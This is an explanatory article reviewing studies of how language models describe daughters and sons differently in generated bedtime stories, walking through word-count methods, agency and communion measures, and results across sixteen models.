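# How AI-generated children's stories describe boys and girls differently

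## What is being compared, and what would count as a stereotype

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a passage in response to a request, called a prompt. Parents and teachers have begun to use language models to write children's stories, and researchers have compared the stories they produce for girls with those they produce for boys. On average, stories for or about boys contain more initiative and skill, while stories for or about girls contain more warmth and more description of looks. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on how researchers prompt the model and what they count.

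*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Writing as "a Persian father," Rooein and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a bedtime story for "my daughter." The story was titled "The Moon and the Little Star." The same request for "my son" produced "The Brave Little Sparrow." They read the girl's title as picturing her as small and shiny, and the boy's as putting bravery first. That is a natural reading, although both titles include "little" and a sparrow is also small.

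### Where families get such stories

A parent can type a request like this into any general chatbot or use a dedicated tool such as Storybook, which Google added to its Gemini app in August 2025. The announcement, Yawili's *Create personal illustrated storybooks in the Gemini app* (2025), describes a ten-page book with pictures and read-aloud narration, available in more than 45 languages. According to the product page, Google's *Gemini Storybook*, users cannot edit the text directly, but they can ask for a new version ("make the story funnier"), print the book or send relatives a link to it. Users must be over 18, so an adult normally types the request and chooses the word "son" or "daughter."

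Schools can also get Storybook. Google (2025) listed the education editions of Workspace, its office software for organizations, among the products that include it, and the University of Washington describes both parents and teachers as users of such tools.

Of the four sample requests in Yawili's announcement, two concern a boy and none mentions a girl. One asks for a story to teach a seven-year-old boy to be kind to his little brother, with an elephant as the main character because the boy loves elephants. This example is useful because the story is for a boy, but its hero is an elephant and its moral is kindness, a trait stereotypically associated with girls.

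### Why one pair of stories proves very little

A language model builds a story word by word rather than looking up a finished one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for." The model gives every possible next word a probability. In a simplified version with only four candidates, "all" gets .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and calculates new probabilities for the next word. A bedtime story takes hundreds of such draws. Two runs of the same request diverge at the first draw that gives a different word, because everything after it builds on that word.

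A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. The model first gives each candidate word *w* a raw score *u(w)*, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by

P(*w*) = exp(*u(w)*/τ) / Σ exp(*u(v)*/τ),

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all the candidates *v*. At τ = 1 the probabilities are the ones above. At τ = 0.5 the chance of "all" rises from .44 to .59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches .95, so that the program writes nearly the same thing every time. At τ = 10 the four words are almost level. The setting stretches or flattens the odds but never reorders them: the likeliest word stays the likeliest. If "brave" outranks "gentle" at some point in a story for a son, it does so at every temperature. That may help explain why researchers at the University of Washington, who varied the setting while testing how models assign a sex to talking animals,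 found that it made little difference.

The odds come from the training text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model exposed to many sentences like "The professor said that he" might learn to associate professors with male pronouns only. In the same way, the word "son" in a prompt could raise the chances of words that tended to appear with "son" in the training text.

The two titles might reflect a real tendency in GPT-4o, or they might differ by chance. On another run, the daughter's story could have been the one with the brave sparrow. Researchers therefore run each prompt several times. They also use matched prompts, which are identical except for one word, so that nothing else in the request can explain a difference.

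Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) did both in *Once Upon a Bias*. Their prompt template specifies a narrator (such as a grandmother), a country the family descends from, and the child's gender. They asked for five stories from each version of the prompt, and compared stories for a daughter only with stories for a son that had the same model, narrator and country.

Each of the five rounds of the experiment called for 420 stories for daughters and 420 for sons from each model. Even with that many stories, some results for GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, changed direction between rounds. Words about initiative and ability ranged from about 2% rarer in the sons' stories than in the daughters' to about 3% more common. Words about kindness and care were rarer in the sons' stories in all five rounds. A single round would therefore have been enough to find the direction of the difference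 for kindness and care, but not for initiative and ability.

A model may not write a very different story each time it is asked. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) had ten models write stories from 44 ideas taken from an online forum for amateur writers. An automatic judge then picked which of two stories had a narrative closer to that of a reference story. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference, the judge picked it 80 to 90% of the time for most models. When the reference and one candidate were both by humans, the judge picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. Changing the temperature barely increased variety. These were not children's stories, so the figures may not carry over exactly. But they suggest that repeated requests mostly produce familiar plots in new wording, so if a model favors certain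 plots for daughters, many daughters will hear them.

The stories in these experiments may differ from the ones parents get at home. Muthukumarana and colleagues, like Rooein and colleagues, sent their own text prompts to models and analyzed the text that came back. A consumer product can add its own instructions, known as a system prompt, before whatever the parent types, and the parent doesn't see them. Those instructions could shrink or enlarge the difference in how stories describe boys and girls. Storybook also draws pictures, which word counts don't measure.

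### Agency and communion

Most of the studies sort story content using two terms from social psychology, agency and communion. Agency covers the qualities a person needs to reach goals, such as being ambitious or capable. Communion covers the qualities that start and sustain relationships, such as being friendly or fair. A common shorthand for the two is "getting ahead" and "getting along." The psychologist David Bakan coined the pair in the 1960s, and *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016) traces it through research on personality, motives, values and stereotypes.

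Agency and communion overlap with competence and warmth, a pair used in research on how people judge social groups, but the two pairs are not the same. Abele and colleagues split agency into assertiveness (ambitious, self-confident) and competence (intelligent, talented), and communion into warmth (friendly, empathetic) and morality (fair, honest). They argue for separating assertiveness from competence because a capable person isn't necessarily driven. They tested the four-part split on about 1,800 people in Asia, Australia, Europe and the United States, and the results supported it.

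*The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (Hentschel, Heilman and Peus, 2019) defines a gender stereotype as a generalization about what men and women are like, usually one that people widely share. These beliefs have not all changed in the same way, which matters when judging stories. *Gender stereotypes have changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2019) pooled 16 American opinion polls of 30,093 adults in total, conducted from 1946 to 2018. Respondents described men as more ambitious and decisive throughout, and increasingly described women as more affectionate and compassionate. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Eagly reports that by 2018, 86% of respondents considered the sexes equally intelligent, while 9% considered women more intelligent and 5% considered men more intelligent. She attributes the pattern to the jobs and family roles in which people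 see men and women. For example, a mother's role calls for caring behavior, and people who see that behavior infer a caring nature.

Hentschel and colleagues found something similar when they asked 628 Americans to rate men, women or themselves. Male and female raters both rated men and women as equally competent in practical matters. Female raters still described women as less assertive than men, but equally independent.

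Suppose a model uses more words like "clever" in stories for sons. A researcher who groups "clever" with "bold" under agency will record a stereotype. But boldness matches what most American adults still believe about men, while cleverness matches what they used to believe, so the two should be counted separately. These surveys should also be applied to children's stories with caution, because they asked adults about adults, and Rooein and colleagues point out that children's own stereotypes can differ from those of adults. Looks fall outside both agency and communion, so a researcher who wants to know whether girls get golden hair more often has to count it separately.

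### Recipient, protagonist and everyone else in the story

The recipient is the child for whom the adult requests the story, and the protagonist is the story's main character. They are often the same sex, but don't have to be. In Yawili's sample request, the recipient is a boy and the protagonist is an elephant of no stated sex. The University of Washington team left out the recipient and looked only at which sex the models gave to an animal.

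A study can also compare all the words in a story. Muthukumarana and colleagues count words from fixed lists (lexicons) wherever they occur, whichever character they describe. If a timid girl meets a kind grandmother and a brave fox in a story told to a daughter, "kind" and "brave" both count toward the total for daughters' stories, though neither describes the heroine. They therefore treat their results as shifts in the language of the stories, and they warn that the protagonist may not share the recipient's gender.

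It is easy to confuse the gender of the protagonist with the gender of the child the story is for. *Biased Tales* reports a 55.26% increase in descriptions of appearance when the protagonist is a girl, according to its abstract, or in stories written for girls, according to its conclusion. The conclusion's wording fits the experiment better because the prompts specified the recipient ("a bedtime story for my daughter").

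The measured difference can depend heavily on whether stories are sorted by the gender of the protagonist or of the child they were written for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 stories for daughters, 60 with a girl as the hero and 40 with a boy, and 100 stories for sons, all with boy heroes. Girl heroes get three remarks about their looks per story and boy heroes get one. Sorted by protagonist, girls receive 200% more such remarks. Sorted by recipient, the daughters' stories average 2.2 remarks against 1 for the sons', which is 120% more. Both figures are correct, and a newspaper could report either as "girls' stories mention looks more." A parent who wants to know what a daughter will hear needs the 120% figure, while someone studying how models portray girls needs the 200% figure.

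### Difference, stereotype and restriction

Some differences between the stories are not stereotypes, and some stereotypes don't take anything away from a child. Muthukumarana and colleagues make these distinctions, which are worth adopting.

A difference is anything that regularly changes in the stories when the recipient changes from a son to a daughter. If daughters' stories mentioned the moon more often, that would be a difference, and perhaps a harmless one. A difference follows a stereotype if it matches a common belief about the sexes, as it would if "brave" appeared more often in sons' stories. It is a restriction if the stories for one sex rarely include certain abilities, activities or roles. Daughters' stories could have somewhat fewer brave characters than sons' stories but still have many, in which case the difference would follow a stereotype without being a restriction. Researchers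 can use word counts to establish a difference and to tell whether it follows a stereotype. Muthukumarana and colleagues acknowledge that establishing a restriction also requires evidence of what the characters do and what part they play in the plot.

Their standard for judging a model is that changing only the child's gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities and roles in its stories when the request does not mention the child's interests. The standard allows personalization, so a parent who writes that her daughter loves ballet should get a story about ballet. It also allows for chance, since one story about a princess does not show a systematic pattern. The stories need not be identical, though it is harder to say what a fair set would look like in practice.

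If girls on average like some subjects more than boys do, the word "daughter" is useful information, and a model that favors those subjects may be making a reasonable guess. Muthukumarana and colleagues argue that the word doesn't indicate whether a particular girl enjoys astronomy or looking after animals. That is slightly overstated, because an average does shift the odds. But a model can also exaggerate an average difference. In the textbook example, a low temperature raised the probability of "all" from .44 to .95 and lowered that of "the" from .33 to .05. If a model exaggerated a slight difference in taste between girls and boys in the same way, it would give nearly every daughter the same kind of story, including the many who would have preferred the other one.

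## Traits given to the protagonist: studies that label descriptions

*Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024) includes an early comparison of generated stories about boys and girls. This report on gender bias in language models comes from IRCAI, a research center in Ljubljana under the auspices of UNESCO. The researchers had Meta's Llama 2 write stories about boys, girls, women and men, and looked for the most overrepresented words in each group. Wössner (2026), in *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?*, reprints the word clouds and calls the differences significant and stereotypical. The report also covered OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. One model described women in domestic roles four times as often as men, according to Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024).

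The report is now mainly of historical interest. Newer models have replaced all three, and Wössner writes that explicit bias has become less pronounced, although implicit bias persists. She gives the example of a hiring model that may prefer a female candidate but still suggest a lower salary for her. Word clouds are also weak evidence. A word can be ten times as common in stories about girls as in stories about boys and still appear in only one in a hundred stories about girls. Word clouds also don't show which character the words describe.

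In *Biased Tales*, the source of the sparrow and little star examples, Rooein and colleagues dealt with the last problem by listing only the main character's traits.

### Making and labeling the stories

A typical prompt in the study reads "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." The parent can be a mother, a father or just a parent, and the child a daughter, a son or just a child. Most prompts also give the parent one of 28 nationalities, six ethnicities or six religions. Counting the option of no background, that makes 41 backgrounds × 3 parents × 3 children = 369 prompts. Rooein and colleagues ran each prompt five times on each of three models, at a temperature of 1: GPT-4o, the small 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. This produced 5,535 stories, or 5,531 after they dropped four that were not in English.

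The prompts are matched across stories for a daughter, a son and a child. Each group has about 1,845 stories, with the same mix of parents, backgrounds and models. But 40 of every 41 prompts mention a nationality, ethnicity or religion, which many parents wouldn't think to type, so the averages describe stories from an unusual set of prompts.

The stories pass the usual checks for children's text. By a standard estimate, people learn the words in them at an average age of 5.9 years, and an automatic toxicity detector gave them an average score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rooein and colleagues point out that a story can pass both checks and still contain a bias that an inattentive parent would miss.

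Two people with experience in computational linguistics read 1,000 randomly chosen stories and listed the protagonist's attributes. GPT-4o labeled the rest. The researchers instructed it to list only attributes found in the text and asked a separate question about physical characteristics. The lists contained 2,536 different attributes, which the researchers sorted into five categories. The percentages are shares of all the attributes.

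| Category | Examples | All models | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | curly blond hair, a soft and gentle voice | 12.7% | 12.2% | 19.1% | 6.5% |
| Emotional | sensitive, happy | 29.3% | 30.4% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Mental | intelligence, curiosity, creativity | 34.2% | 34.5% | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| Moral | kindness, generosity | 19.0% | 20.0% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Other | a spark within her heart | 4.9% | 2.9% | 8.2% | 3.3% |

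Rooein and colleagues call the differences among the models minor, which is fair for mental traits but not for physical ones. The share of physical traits is about three times as large in Llama 3's stories as in Mixtral's.

The categories don't match the distinction between agency and communion. Kindness counts as moral and sensitivity as emotional, though both are communal, and it isn't obvious where bravery belongs. Researchers therefore have to look at the individual words to find out whether girls get less agency.

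To check the labels, the researchers compared the lists that different annotators had made for the same story. A program turns each list into a vector, a long row of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between their vectors **a** and **b**,

cos θ = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two people's lists had an average similarity of 0.85, and the human lists and GPT-4o's an average of 0.75.

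These scores are hard to interpret because storybook heroes are all rather alike. The lists "kind, brave, curious" and "gentle, bold, clever" share no words but would probably score well too. Interpreting the scores would require knowing how similar the lists are for two unrelated stories.

Using GPT-4o as an annotator may also bias the labels, because it was given the full text of each story, which usually showed whether the hero was a girl. If GPT-4o associates girls with gentleness when writing stories, it may also be more likely to list "gentle" when labeling a story about a girl, and some of the measured difference would then come from the labeling. Human annotators can have the same bias. Researchers could test for it by masking names and pronouns before labeling.

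### Words that go with daughters and words that go with sons

For each word, Rooein and colleagues calculated the correlation between its presence and the child named in the prompt. They print correlations as percentages, so "15% flower" means a correlation of 0.15. It doesn't mean that 15% of daughters' stories have a flower in them. These are the six strongest words for each sex:

| Where the words come from | Daughter | Son |
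|---|---|---|
| Protagonist's attributes, all models | hair .11, black .08, gentle .08, imaginative .07, bright .05, loving .05 | young .14, adventurous .06, hero .06, brave .05, eager .05, wise .05 |
| Protagonist's attributes, GPT-4o | smile .19, hair .18, eyes .18, heart .16, light .15, golden .15 | adventurous .19, curious .16, brave .14, eager .11, courageous .10, determined .09 |
| Whole story, all models | flower .15, garden .14, love .13, sky .12, night .11, light .11 | set .11, wisdom .09, dragon .08, returned .07, way .07, deep .07 |

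The protagonists' attributes mostly follow familiar stereotypes, with hair and gentleness for girls and adventure and courage for boys. But "imaginative" is associated with daughters, and the word most strongly associated with sons is "young," which fits no obvious stereotype.

All the correlations are small. Suppose a word appears in a share *p*₁ of the stories in one group and *p*₂ in another group of the same size, and in a share *p* of all of them. The correlation is then

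*r* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (2√(*p*(1 − *p*))).

For a word found in half of all stories, the denominator is 1, so the correlation equals the gap between the groups. A correlation of 0.15, as for "flower," would then mean that the word appears in 57.5% of one group's stories and 42.5% of the other's. A correlation of 0.05, as for "brave," would mean 52.5% and 47.5%. If only a tenth of all stories contained the word, a correlation of 0.05 would mean 11.5% and 8.5%. A parent who compared ten stories of each kind would be unlikely to notice a difference that small. But some cultural differences would be easy to notice, such as the correlation of 0.87 between "desert" and a Middle Eastern parent.

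The pattern is clearer in GPT-4o alone than in the three models pooled. The correlation for "adventurous" is 0.19 in GPT-4o, compared with 0.06 in the pooled data, and for "brave" it is 0.14, compared with 0.05. All six words for sons describe character, while at least half of those for daughters describe a face or hair. This is the best evidence of a stereotype in the study, and GPT-4o is the only one of the three models that many parents were likely to be using.

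Words from the whole story are harder to interpret because they may not describe the protagonist. Flowers in daughters' stories and dragons in sons' stories seem stereotyped, but a dragon can be the boy's enemy, his friend or the hero of the story. The "wisdom" in sons' stories may also belong to another character, perhaps a grandfather, since "grandfather" is the word most strongly associated with sons in Llama 3's stories, with a correlation of 0.14.

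### Magic and money

GPT-4o also labeled where each story takes place and how well off its characters are. Magical or imaginary places are the setting for 20.4% of stories for daughters, 17.9% for a "child", and 15.0% for sons. Stories for sons are more often set in mountains (23.8% against 19.4% for daughters). About 46% of stories for each of these two groups are set in forests or other green places.

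The gap of 5.4 percentage points in magical settings is probably real. With 1,845 stories in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 2.5 points or more only about one time in 20. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence because it treats every story as independent, while five runs of the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

Part of the preprint's settings table is unreliable. The rows for Hindu, Muslim and Christian parents are identical to those for fathers, mothers and parents, almost certainly by mistake. The rows for daughters and sons are not duplicated in this way.

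Characters are wealthy in 7.8% of stories for daughters, 3.4% of those for sons and 3.1% of those for a "child", so the word "daughter" accounts for the difference. The reason is probably princesses. Rooein and colleagues trace the wealth in stories for Iranian and Egyptian families to royal figures, and in GPT-4o's stories "princess" is the word most strongly correlated with daughters (0.27).

Wealthy characters are 131% more common in daughters' stories than in sons', but the absolute difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 92% of daughters' stories have no wealthy characters.

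### What "55% more" amounts to

The study's headline result, the 55.26% increase in descriptions of appearance for girls, is also a relative figure. Rooein and colleagues kept it in the abstract of the version they published in November 2025. The abstract doesn't give the two counts behind the percentage, but readers can roughly estimate the absolute difference from the trait categories.

Physical traits make up 12.7% of all attributes. Suppose that this is also the average for daughters' and sons' stories taken together, and that both groups have equally many attributes. If the boys' share is *b*, then

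(*b* + 1.5526*b*) / 2 = 12.7%,

which makes *b* about 10.0% and the girls' share about 15.4%. In stories that mention ten traits of the hero, a boy would get one physical trait on average and a girl one and a half. That is much less dramatic than "55% more" sounds, since most of what a girl hears about the heroine would still concern her character. But the difference would add up. Over a year of nightly stories, it would come to about 200 extra remarks on how the heroine looks or sounds.

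The same relative increase would produce a gap of about 8 percentage points in Llama 3's stories and less than 3 in Mixtral's, because Llama 3 describes bodies much more than Mixtral does.

The 55.26% figure may be less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because 59 physical traits against 38 would give the same percentage as 5,900 against 3,800. If the researchers counted traits in all the stories for daughters and sons, the totals are probably in the hundreds for each group, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Chance would be a more plausible explanation if they counted only the 90 stories for daughters and sons whose prompts mention no background. Their physical category also includes voices, so "appearance" may be too narrow a word for what they counted.

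Rooein and colleagues write that physical traits account for 44% of the top six words in stories where the prompt mentions only gender. This is a share of a short list of distinctive words, not of all descriptions. In the list for all the stories, some of the physical words come from stories for a "child," where the top words include "fur" and "white coat." When the prompt didn't give the child's sex, the hero was evidently often an animal.

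### Guessing the child from the story

Rooein and colleagues also tested whether a program could work out from a finished story whether the parent had asked for a daughter, a son or a child. They deleted "girl," "boy" and "child" from the text and gave every remaining word a weight. In its standard form, the weight is

count × log(*N*/*n*),

where the count is the number of times the word occurs in the story, *N* is the number of stories and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word like "the," which is in every story, gets a weight of zero, while "dragon" gets a high one. A small neural network then learned to predict the child from the weights. It trained on four fifths of the stories and guessed the remaining fifth, and the researchers repeated this until every story had served as a test.

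The network was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 33.4% for always giving the most common answer. When the researchers ran the test on one model at a time, accuracy was 66.0% for GPT-4o, 58.9% for Llama 3 and 56.3% for Mixtral.

The network would score 57.7% if about 37% of the stories made the answer certain and it had to guess among three answers for the rest, because 0.37 + 0.63/3 = 0.58. For GPT-4o, the share would be about half. Real stories probably contain many weak clues instead, but they clearly overlap a great deal. A better program might find less overlap, because this network ignores word order and can't distinguish a story in which Lily rescues the dragon from one in which the dragon rescues Lily.

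The accuracy also doesn't measure stereotyping, most obviously because names can raise it. "Lily" is one of the two strongest words for daughters in all three models, while "Amir" is the strongest for sons in GPT-4o's stories and "Liam" in Mixtral's. The researchers mention deleting only "girl," "boy" and "child." A network that learns to recognize these names has found a harmless difference between the stories. Removing the names and running the test again would show how much of the accuracy comes from what happens in the stories.

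The single accuracy figure also combines different kinds of mistakes. Confusing a son's story with a "child's" is less informative than confusing it with a daughter's, which is the mistake a parent would mainly want to know about.

The network was much better at predicting the parent's ethnicity, with 85.2% accuracy against a baseline of 16.7%. It was only slightly better than the baseline at predicting whether a mother, a father or a "parent" had asked (40.9% against 33.4%). By this measure, the child's gender affects the story more than the parent's gender does, but much less than the family's ethnicity does.

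These results come from English stories written by three models that were current in 2024. Researchers have since built a multilingual version of the dataset. Muthukumarana and colleagues, who counted words in stories from sixteen models, found smaller differences.

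## Word counts across sixteen models

Muthukumarana and colleagues tested more models than Rooein and colleagues did and used a simpler measure, which was how often words from fixed lists appeared in each story. A program can count words in tens of thousands of stories without a second language model judging what the hero is like, so this method avoids the labeling problem in *Biased Tales*. But the counts don't show which character a word describes or what the word means in context.

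### The prompt and the stories

In the prompt, a narrator is "telling a short bedtime story to my [CHILD-GENDER] child" in a family that "descends from a rich culture in" a named country. The narrator asks for a complete story of 100 to 200 words. The researchers used 35 countries and 12 narrators: mother, father, grandmother, grandfather, older sister, older brother, aunt, uncle, nanny, teacher, family doctor and cousin. With 16 models, two genders and five stories from each version of the prompt, that makes

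16 × 35 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 67,200 stories.

The researchers removed 4,327 of these, mostly refusals and empty or failed outputs, and kept 62,873. Some comparisons cover only 15 models because the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, produced too few usable stories.

The paper is not entirely clear about the prompts the models received. Muthukumarana and colleagues describe the two versions as "daughter" and "son," but the template they print would produce something like "my female child," which few parents would write and draws more attention to the child's sex. They also say they asked for one main character and a clear moral lesson, but neither request appears in the printed template. Asking for a moral lesson could add words about kindness and honesty to every story. Anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment would need the exact wording.

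The stories are only 150 words long. In a longer one, a timid girl would have time to become brave, and the counts might look different. All the prompts are in English, follow the same template, and mention the family's heritage, so the study can't show what happens when a parent simply asks for a story for a daughter.

### What the lists contain

The main results use two word lists, one for agency and one for communion. Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019) built the lists in *The Big Two Dictionaries* and checked them against people's ratings of text. When they applied the lists to job advertisements, those for male-dominated jobs contained more agentic than communal words, and the reverse was true for female-dominated jobs. The lists can therefore detect a gender stereotype in at least one kind of writing.

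A second set of lists divides agency into ability and assertiveness, and communion into sociability and morality. This is nearly the same four-part split that Abele and colleagues tested. Each quality has a "high" list and a "low" list. Nicolas and Bai (2021), in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, started from words like these:

| Quality | High | Low |
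|---|---|---|
| Ability | competent, intelligent, educated | incompetent, unable |
| Assertiveness | confident, independent, determined | diffident, dependent |
| Sociability | friendly, warm, outgoing | unfriendly, cold, shy |
| Morality | trustworthy, sincere, fair | insincere, unfair |

They expanded the lists with synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. The finished lists covered over 80% of the descriptions Americans gave of social groups, while words taken directly from earlier research covered 20%.

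Muthukumarana and colleagues added two short word lists, for career and family, from a well-known test of bias in language software. None of the lists covers physical appearance, so the study can't confirm or refute the 55.26% figure in *Biased Tales*.

The counting program recognizes whole words, beginnings of words and some phrases. It skips negated words, so "not brave" counts as neither bravery nor timidity. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, a comparison of software that checks job advertisements, found that different ways of matching text to word lists can give significantly different results.

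Nicolas and Bai validated their lists on explicit descriptions of people, but bedtime stories also describe blankets and weather. A program that matches words would count the "warm" in "a warm blanket" as sociability and the "cold" in "a cold night" as its opposite. Such mistakes could distort the comparison if they are not equally common in stories for daughters and sons. Rooein and colleagues found that "light" and "garden" were more common in daughters' stories. If that light is often described as "warm", some of the extra sociability counted in daughters' stories comes from descriptions of light rather than people.

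### Turning counts into percentages

The stories for sons contain 203,607 agency words and those for daughters 187,660. To allow for differences in length, the researchers convert the counts into rates:

rate = 1,000 × (matching words / all words).

The agency rate is 32.14 per 1,000 words for daughters and 34.88 for sons. The communion rate is 49.33 for daughters and 46.00 for sons. The researchers compare each pair of rates with a log-rate ratio,

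*G* = log(son rate / daughter rate),

where log is the natural logarithm. For agency, 34.88/32.14 is 1.085, so *G* is 0.082. A positive *G* means that the words are more common in sons' stories, and a negative *G* means that they are more common in daughters' stories.

The logarithm makes *G* symmetric around zero. A word twice as common in sons' stories has a *G* of 0.69, and a word half as common has a *G* of −0.69. As percentages, these differences would be +100% and −50%, which look unequal. The percentage difference equals 100 × (*e*^*G* − 1).

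Some models use more agency words than others whoever the story is for, and some countries or narrators may prompt more of them. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that compares daughters' and sons' stories only when they share the same model, country and narrator. For each such combination *k*, it assumes that

log(expected matches) = log(number of words) + α*ₖ* + θ*x*,

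where *x* is +1 for a son and −1 for a daughter. The term α*ₖ* represents how common the words are in that combination generally. For stories of equal length, subtracting the daughter's version from the son's gives (α*ₖ* + θ) − (α*ₖ* − θ) = 2θ, so α*ₖ* drops out and 2θ is the adjusted *G*.

The adjustment changes little because the experiment was already nearly balanced. Adjusted *G* is 0.082 for agency and −0.069 for communion. Agency words are therefore 8.5% more common in sons' stories (95% confidence interval about 7.8% to 9.3%), and communion words are 6.7% less common (about 6.1% to 7.3%).

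These differences are well established but small. In a 150-word story, the expected number of agency words is

150 × 32.14/1,000 = 4.8 for a daughter and 150 × 34.88/1,000 = 5.2 for a son.

Stories for sons average about 0.4 more agency words than stories for daughters, or one extra word every two or three stories. Stories for daughters average half a word more for communion (7.4 against 6.9).

### The balance between agency and communion

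Muthukumarana and colleagues combine the two results in a measure they call recipient stereotype alignment, or RSA. First they divide agency words by communion words, separately for each sex:

- Daughters: 187,660 / 288,064 = 0.65
- Sons: 203,607 / 268,497 = 0.76

In other words, daughters' stories have 65 agency words for every 100 communion words, and sons' stories have 76. RSA is the logarithm of the sons' ratio minus the logarithm of the daughters' ratio. This is the same as subtracting one log-rate ratio from the other:

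RSA = *G*(agency) − *G*(communion) = 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151.

Since *e*^0.151 is 1.163, the ratio of agency to communion words is 16.3% higher in sons' stories.

The 16.3% figure is larger than either of the two differences behind it because it adds them together. Sons' stories contain only 8.5% more agency words than daughters' stories, so calling them "16% more agentic" is misleading. Communion words outnumber agency words in stories for both sexes, but this doesn't show that the stories are mainly about kindness. The two word lists differ in coverage, so their totals aren't directly comparable, and only the change from daughters to sons is meaningful.

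More than 98% of stories for each sex contain at least one agency word, and the same is true of communion words. Under the distinction Muthukumarana and colleagues draw, the result is a difference that follows a stereotype rather than evidence of a restriction, because neither sex goes without either kind of word.

### Bold, clever and friendly

The narrower lists give a more informative picture. The last column shows the difference in a 150-word story, calculated from the rates.

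| Words | Daughters, per 1,000 words | Sons, per 1,000 words | Change for sons | Extra words per 150-word story for sons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% | +0.41 |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% | −0.50 |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% | +0.41 |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% | +0.47 |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% | −0.82 |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% | +0.08 |
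| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% | −0.03 |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% | +0.003 |

The rows can't be added up, because a word can be on more than one list.

The increase in assertiveness matches the beliefs found in surveys by Eagly and colleagues and by Hentschel and colleagues, but the increase in ability doesn't. If the count is right, the models reproduce an older stereotype that most adults have given up. But there is considerable doubt about the count, because human readers' judgments of ability in a sample of the stories had almost no relation to the word counts.

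The two parts of communion also show different patterns. Words such as "friendly" are much rarer in sons' stories, while words about fairness and honesty are very slightly more common. The gap in friendliness words is the largest difference in the table when measured in words per story.

Muthukumarana and colleagues report that the balance of high to low sociability words is slightly higher in sons' stories, with an RSA of 0.031. RSA is the high list's *G* minus the low list's *G*. The high list's *G* is −0.156, so the low list's must be −0.156 − 0.031 = −0.187. Words such as "shy" and "unfriendly" are therefore about 17% rarer in sons' stories too. Boys hear less about how sociable characters are, in either direction, rather than hearing about colder characters.

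Low-morality words such as "unfair" are 19.0% more common in sons' stories. These words might describe villains rather than the boys themselves, since a story about a boy who outwits a cheat would contain both assertive words and words about dishonesty. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

### Why "112% more" means almost nothing

Career words have by far the largest percentage difference in the study. They are more than twice as common in sons' stories as in daughters' (112.4% more), and the difference is statistically significant.

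But all the stories together contained only 320 career words, roughly 100 for daughters and 220 for sons. At those rates, a family that read one 150-word story a night would come across a career word about once a year with a daughter and twice a year with a son. Three of the models (GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B) never used a career word for either sex.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 174%. The career list has only eight entries, so it must miss most of the jobs a character could have. If the girls in these stories became fishers and the boys became kings, the list probably wouldn't show it.

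The percentage for career is six times the percentage for assertiveness, but the difference in assertiveness adds more than 150 times as many words to a story.

### Whether the pattern holds across models

The researchers tested these models. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Family | Models |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.2 1B |
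| Mistral | Mistral 7B v0.3, Mistral NeMo 12B |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 3B |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B |
| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS 20B |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

All 15 models with enough usable stories used a higher ratio of agency to communion words in sons' stories than in daughters' stories. If each model were equally likely to have the higher ratio for sons or for daughters, the chance that all 15 would have it for sons would be 1 in 32,768. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because models from the same developer resemble one another, but the pattern appears in all six model families, each from a different company.

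The evidence is also strong for most individual models. For each model, the researchers shuffled the "daughter" and "son" labels 2,000 times among stories with the same country and narrator, to see how often chance would produce a difference as large as the real one. They tested eight pairs of qualities this way. Because running more tests raises the risk of a false positive, they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Fourteen of the 15 models passed the corrected test for agency and communion.

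The exception is Mistral 7B, where the ratio of agency to communion words is only about 2.5% higher for sons and the confidence interval includes zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is at the other extreme, with an RSA of 0.402, which means its ratio is about 49% higher for sons, three times the overall figure. It is also the newest model in the study, so newer models don't necessarily treat daughters and sons more alike. But one model isn't enough to show that they are getting worse, and the gap for GPT-4.1, from 2025, is well below average.

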